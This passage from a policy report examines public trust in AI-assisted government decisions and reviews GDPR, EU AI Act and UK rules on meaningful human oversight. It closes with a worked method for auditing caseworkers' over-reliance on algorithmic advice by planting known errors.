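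The study also can't really separate the three problems. In a pretest with 301 other people, the paragraph about contestability increased agreement that the government could no longer function without AI. The increase was 1.31 points, almost as large as the 1.57 points from the paragraph about dependency. Participants seem to have formed one bad impression of the whole system.

Participants rated statements about "this country", and the typical participant finished the survey in six and a half minutes. Few people change their opinion of their real government by more than a point in that time, so participants were probably rating the imaginary government described to them. The results are good evidence of how people would judge such a system if they believed the description. Testing "failure by success" would mean following public opinion for years as a real service changed.

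### Whom the public blames

Albright explained the Kentucky bail decisions by arguing that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would let judges share the blame. Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

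Among 2,765 respondents, people blamed a judge who received an algorithm's advice slightly more than one who decided alone. The increase was 9% of the blame scale if the judge followed the advice and about 6% if the judge rejected it. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Advice from a probation officer had a similar effect. The small increases disappeared in a second study with a new sample, so they may not be real, but following the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame in either study. Some people seem to have blamed the judge more because they thought the judge had let the algorithm decide.

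Albright could still be right about why judges follow recommendations. Judges may wrongly expect the recommendations to protect them from public blame, or they may care more about what colleagues and local reporters think. The experiment also covered only a release that ended badly. People might react differently to a judge who follows advice to jail someone harmless, though they might never learn of the mistake. But the results support Elish's idea that blame falls on the nearest human, even though officials who use AI may feel less accountable.

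Agencies don't seem to escape blame either, at least in the Netherlands. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people there and found that they held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. Respondents assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. An agency that buys its software could therefore face less public pressure over the same harm, even though it chose the product and decided how to use it.

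Research on private employers had a different result. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, mainly because they were less likely to think it had a prejudiced motive, and they were also less likely to hold the company responsible. Perhaps people expect more of a government because they can't avoid dealing with it. Dutch citizens may also have learned from the childcare benefits scandal to blame the state for what its software does. Running the Dutch experiment in a country without such a scandal would help separate these explanations.

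### What people want from an official who uses AI

In *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations*, Johannesson and Arnesen report experiments from the Norwegian Citizen Panel, a regular survey. They tested whether the importance people place on various traits in frontline officials changes when the officials use AI for decision support. When officials used AI, people sometimes wanted them to be more like themselves and tended to consider technical expertise less important. Johannesson and Arnesen suggest that as AI takes over technical judgements, people care more about empathy and shared experience.

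That preference makes sense if the AI is reliable, but officials with less expertise may miss its mistakes, as the Los Angeles caseworkers often did. An agency that hired for empathy and cut back on technical training might please the public while catching fewer mistakes. Researchers could usefully repeat the question after telling people how often the system is wrong.

People's wish for officials who resemble them also affects whether they want a human to decide at all. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Participants, especially those from racial minorities, preferred minority officials to AI. Whether people will accept a human decision-maker therefore depends partly on who that human is. Someone who expects unfair treatment from the available officials may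 see less to lose from a machine.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Conditional Values* (2026) cites research by Molina and Sundar which found that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI under some conditions. Other research suggests that people who trust their institutions are more likely to trust AI. Both can be true, because one person may accept a government algorithm because she trusts the government, and another because he distrusts its staff. A survey that reported only average support would not show this difference, but a scandal involving the algorithm would probably affect the two people differently.

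The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports a UK experiment about visas and parking permits, which also found that people worry about human bias. People favoured AI where they thought officials had too much discretion. More human involvement generally made AI more acceptable, but accuracy and cost mattered more. For parking permits, people preferred to limit the human role when it involved a lot of discretion.

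These findings suggest that the public may not always want a human in charge. If a tool is right 95% of the time and an official who can change its results lowers that to 90%, many people might prefer the tool alone. But they would need to know both figures, which agencies often can't supply. Claimants would also have to decide whether to believe the agency's figures, whereas respondents in an experiment can accept the accuracy they are given.

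In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), neither the stakes of a decision nor the civil servant's role in it significantly affected how fair people thought the process was or how willing they were to use it. The 43 participants used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and, with more at stake, to apply for social housing. For some the AI decided alone, for others a civil servant supervised it, and for the rest a civil servant decided with its advice. The researchers ran the kiosk from behind the scenes, so there was no working AI system.

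In interviews, the same people valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted to explain their circumstances before a decision and to talk to someone afterwards if they needed to appeal.

The ratings contradict the interviews less than they seem to. With about 14 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Participants may also not have noticed which version they were using. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the study, says that many thought the AI was mainly in control even when a civil servant was involved. If so, people in all three groups were rating much the same experience, which would explain the results well, though the vendor's summary is weaker evidence than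 the study itself.

It also reports that participants readily accepted AI alone for the identity card but wanted a human for the housing application. The imaginary applicant needed an extra room for his son's visits, and the rules left that to a civil servant's discretion. The two tasks therefore differed in how much judgement they required as well as in their stakes. To separate these factors, researchers could add a high-stakes decision with a clear rule, such as whether someone has lived in the country long enough to qualify for a pension.

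### Does a visible human restore legitimacy?

Governments often respond to public scepticism by promising that a human will stay involved. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes this as an apparent compromise between the benefits of algorithms and people's objections to inhuman, inflexible systems. Such a promise can win approval in surveys, but that approval may depend very little on what the human does.

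In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 223 people about a city's system for finding illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought the decision-maker was more capable and more benevolent when a human worked with the AI than when the AI worked alone. Whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public, made no clear difference by itself. Two earlier studies, in which a human supervised the AI's decisions, found no significant difference in how fair people thought the process was, so the benefit of mentioning a human is uncertain.

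People reading a short description of an AI-assisted decision can't check whether the human involved has the time, knowledge or power to change the result. The Australian government could truthfully say that a person approves every funding level in its aged-care system, although that person can't choose a different one.

Wuttke and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how people react when they learn that human approval is often a formality. The contestability paragraphs for tax and welfare stated that a human had to approve each decision but that most went through without proper review. Requiring human approval was not enough to preserve trust, which was about 0.9 to 1 point lower than in the versions that mentioned only benefits. The same paragraphs also described staff cuts and difficult appeals, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the lack of proper review.

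A visible human therefore probably gives people a sense of control as long as they assume the human can act. If they later learn that the human can't, the agency may lose more trust than if it had never implied that a human was in control. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same decision letter with an official's name on it. Half would then learn that the official can change the result and has 20 minutes for each file, and half that she can't change anything. If both groups accepted the decision equally, their acceptance would depend on the official's name and not on her power to change the result.

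### What opinions about imaginary systems can predict

Survey experiments are better at comparing features of an AI system than at predicting how much support it will have. The same respondents might rate a system higher when comparing it with a slow office than with a fast one. They also have nothing at stake, whereas someone whose claim has just been refused may care much more about being able to appeal, and someone who is paid quickly may never ask who made the decision.

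Many people won't know that an agency used AI until something goes wrong. Their opinions about a detailed description of that use are therefore more useful for predicting how they would react to a news report or an inquiry than how satisfied they would be with everyday service.

Reassuring descriptions may have less effect than alarming ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI did little to change people's trust in government projects or their support for them. Existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted trust and support better. The British participants changed their answers much more, but they had read about specific faults in a system they were asked to imagine as real. An agency shouldn't expect a statement of principles to undo the effect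 of a well-documented failure.

A benefits office could get better evidence from people who have received real decisions. It could randomly choose which claimants get a letter with the name and phone number of an official who can reopen the case, while everyone keeps the same right of appeal. Six months later, it could compare how many people in each group had called, how many decisions had changed, and how fair people thought the process was. It should report the results separately for people whose claims it refused, because legitimacy matters most when someone has to accept a decision they didn't want.

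## Rules that require human oversight, and whether they work

People who receive a decision letter can't tell whether the official named on it had any real say in the decision. Several governments have adopted laws and policies to ensure that officials have a real say, or at least to define when a decision counts as automated.

### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Public agencies will mostly have to rely on a law that authorises the decision.

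Article 22 can cover some scores used in decision support, even when a person makes the final decision. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

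The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA, having decided nothing, wouldn't have to explain it.

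The case was about private lending, but public agencies also have to follow the GDPR, so the same reasoning could cover a benefits office that refuses nearly everyone a contractor's model rates as a fraud risk. A national law could still authorise this practice, but it would have to give claimants safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene and the right to challenge the result.

It is hard to prove how strongly an official draws on a score. The court relied on how often low scores and refusals went together, which may be good enough evidence for a bank that knows little else about an applicant. But judges in Dane County matched a recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it, so high agreement doesn't always mean strong influence. An agency could measure the influence by hiding the score in a random share of cases, though Article 22 doesn't require this.

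The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also covers systems that only advise. Its "high-risk" category includes many tools for decisions about benefits, asylum and policing. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), agencies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

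A caseworker can finish a training course on automation bias and still accept wrong advice. Neither article requires an agency to measure how much wrong advice its officials accept, or specifies how much time they need for each case. An agency could therefore meet most of the wording by training its officials well and letting them override the advice, even if they had only two minutes for each case.

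These duties don't apply yet. An EU amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses that concern officials, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. But developers and agencies must ensure that systems meant for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

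### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK used to have the same Article 22, but has loosened its rules on fully automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation can fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

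The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Australia's aged-care delegates would not meet this standard, because they approve a level of home support but can't choose a different one.

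The test gives agencies a reason to overstate what their officials do, because an agency that says its officials are meaningfully involved doesn't owe people the safeguards for automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found many private employers described their recruitment software as decision support, but often no one was meaningfully involved and the software was in effect making the decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence of inconsistent practice. These findings don't show how often public agencies do the same.

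The intelligence services have a much weaker test. The rules on automation don't apply to their decisions if the process gives a person the opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" the decision. An officer who routinely clicked "accept" without reading anything would probably satisfy that wording.

Some details remain unsettled. The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could tighten or relax the test.

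### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when more is at stake. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes the directive then in force, which required a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases. The government has since revised the directive, so the current wording may differ.

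US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also set minimum practices for high-impact uses, including human oversight, operator training and a way for people to appeal. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among the states building their own frameworks, which include inventories, impact assessments and human review (Spatola 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*).

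### Can people do what the rules expect?

Green, who also worked on the loan and bail experiments described earlier, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some stress that officials may depart from the advice, and others require oversight to be meaningful. All of them depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues from earlier research that people can't do this reliably, since they accept bad advice, reject good advice, and often do no better when given explanations or training.

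If Green is right, these policies can do harm as well as fail to help. They give agencies a false sense of security about using a flawed tool. They also help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Dedyaev similarly concludes from Green's survey that a reviewer may legitimise the output instead of correcting it.

Wrong suggestions misled the Los Angeles caseworkers even on easy questions, which is good evidence for part of this argument. But it would go too far to conclude that people can't oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County avoided many of their tool's errors, and treats better forms of oversight as an open question. The Allegheny staff and the Dane County judges had other information about each case, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had to rely on memory. Oversight may work best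 where officials have their own source of information about the case, and a law could require such a source more easily than it could require vigilance.

Researchers have done less to test whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools. In the experiment on illegal holiday rentals, participants thought more highly of the decision-maker when a human worked with the AI, so a powerless official could plausibly help a bad tool win approval. To show that this happens, researchers would have to compare the tools that similar agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule.

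Green proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A fair version of this rule would also count the mistakes officials make without the tool, because banning a flawed tool doesn't help claimants if unaided decisions are worse. The rule would also have to make agencies wait for the evidence, which Dane County didn't do before extending its risk score.

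To encourage testing, Caputo proposes that judges defer more readily to an agency that has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would also keep a file on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so this might cost less than justifying each one. But an audit of the software alone can't show what officials do when the software is wrong, so it would miss the problem Green describes.

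### Ways to strengthen review

Supporters of oversight can reply to Green that agencies have hardly tried to design it well. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) draws on a workshop with advocates, officials and other experts to consider how human oversight should work in US public benefits. Only trials can show which ideas from such workshops reduce mistakes, and few trials have tested officials, since most studies of reliance on AI use lay people.

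Officials could record their own judgement before they see the advice. This keeps them in practice and shows how often the tool changes their minds, but it may make the tool less useful. In the two Colorado studies of child protection teams, the score seemed to matter more where teams saw it before their main discussion, but the counties also differed in other ways. A county could find out whether the timing matters by randomly varying when teams see the score.

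Showing a tool's uncertainty could help officials focus on its riskiest advice. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and officials have time to check 200 files and catch 70% of the errors in them. If they choose files at random, they will catch about 14 errors. If the tool marks 200 cases as uncertain and these contain half its errors, they will catch 35. The gain disappears if the tool is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so the agency has to test for that first. Officials also have to use the information, but the Douglas County teams ignored the probabilities on their screen.

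Explanations have had disappointing results so far. They made no clear difference to Dutch police officers' trust, and in another experiment described earlier, a display with explanations led people to accept more advice, right or wrong. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. A link from a summary to the exact line of an asylum interview would be quick to check, but a fluent paragraph of reasoning might take as long to check as the file itself.

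Laws often require training, but its content matters. Some Douglas County caseworkers still misunderstood their tool after training. In the aircraft experiment, weaker participants used AI advice better if they knew more about AI, but Horowitz and Kahn didn't test whether training would have the same effect. A more direct approach would be to give officials practice files in which some of the advice is wrong, then show them which errors they missed.

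Agencies could also tell officials in advance that they will have to justify their decisions. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed an experiment on such prompts because research in social psychology suggests that they reduce bias, but they report no results in their abstract. Prompts might backfire if officials think that following the tool is the easiest choice to defend, as some bail judges facing re-election may have thought. Asking officials which facts they checked might work better than warning them that they will be blamed for a bad outcome.

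An improvement in the first week may not last. In an essay, the social psychologist Spatola reports that people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. The essay gives no figures, but this finding is a good reason to repeat any test after several months of normal use.

### Planting known errors

An agency can measure over-reliance by planting recommendations that it knows are wrong. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

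Suppose an office plants 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 20. They accepted the other 30, so over-reliance on the planted errors is 60%. The office should also check how reviewers handled the remaining 950 cases, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose they rejected 57 of these, and a panel of experienced colleagues found that 19 of those recommendations were wrong and 38 were right.

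| | Planted errors | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers rejected | 20 | 19 |
| Right recommendations that reviewers rejected | 0 | 38 |

If reviewers catch real errors at the same 40% rate as planted ones, the 19 real errors they caught imply about 48 in all (19 ÷ 0.4), of which they missed about 29. Without the planted errors, the office could not estimate how many real ones its reviewers were missing.

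The audit also shows that review is making decisions worse. If these are yes-or-no cases and the reviewer's decision is final, reviewers corrected 19 mistakes and made 38 new ones. The tool alone would have got about 48 of the 950 cases wrong, compared with about 67 after review. Reviewers rejected only about 4% of the tool's correct recommendations, but the tool was right so often that these rejections outnumbered the corrections.

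The office could solve this without banning overrides by sending every rejection to an experienced colleague for review. If that colleague always decided correctly, only the 29 missed errors would remain. This would take 57 extra reviews, or three for each error corrected.

Fifty planted errors give a rough estimate of over-reliance. With 20 caught, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. The office would need about 370 planted errors to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, which would take 7,400 cases if it planted errors as often as before. It would need about 100 planted errors with a remedy and 100 without to have a good chance of detecting a cut in over-reliance from 60% to 40%, and nearly 400 in each group for a cut from 60% to 50%. It would need more planted errors for each of these purposes if reviewers differ a lot in how much they catch.

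The results are weak evidence about individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each saw five planted errors, a typical reviewer who caught 40% of errors would miss all five about 8% of the time. An office that disciplined reviewers based on these results would often punish them for bad luck.

The errors an office plants to test its reviewers have to resemble the tool's real ones. Successful appeals are a good source of examples, although they leave out mistakes that nobody challenged. If the office plants only wrong dates and misspelt names, reviewers will catch most of them and the office will underestimate how many serious errors get through. For a tool that summarises interviews, some planted summaries should leave out an important fact, because omissions are harder to notice than misstatements.

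Reviewers should also work under their normal caseload and not know which files are tests. The office could put closed cases into the ordinary queue with the names and dates changed, so that no real claimant is affected. It should tell staff that such tests happen, but this may make them more careful, and the audit would then understate their usual over-reliance. Bainbridge's work on monitoring suggests that people pay less attention when little goes wrong, so planting errors too often could also make reviewers more careful than usual. In this example, the planted errors roughly double the number that reviewers see. Planting ten errors per 1,000 cases over a longer period would be more realistic.

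### How much freedom should officials have?

People who accept that current oversight is weak still disagree about what to do. Some want to strengthen review, as the AI Act tries to do. To support their case, they need trials showing that a remedy helps officials catch more wrong advice without rejecting so much good advice that decisions get worse overall. The trials should last for months, test officials with normal workloads, and measure how much time the extra review takes away from other claimants.

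Others would let officials override freely, because officials know things about people that no tool records. Dedyaev adds that bad automated systems are hard to undo. Michigan activated its unemployment fraud system with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. An official who could override the system might have helped some claimants much sooner. This position needs evidence that overrides correct more mistakes than they create, and that officials don't use them mainly to help people they sympathise with. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would not meet the first requirement.

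Australia's health department took a third approach when it limited discretion to keep aged-care funding consistent. An agency that does this needs evidence that its algorithm is more accurate, not just more consistent, than officials who can override it, including in unusual cases. It also needs an appeal process that finds the remaining mistakes. The number of appeals doesn't show whether the process does this, because people who don't know that a result is wrong won't appeal. To find out, the agency would have to have experts review a random sample of decisions.

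An agency could compare all three approaches in one trial by randomly assigning cases to officials who can override the tool freely, to officials whose overrides go to a colleague for a second look, or to the tool alone with a right of appeal. Experts who didn't know which cases were in which group would then review a sample from each. The best approach might depend on the type of case. An official can add little when a clear rule sets how long someone must have lived in a country, but whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" may depend on facts the tool never receives.
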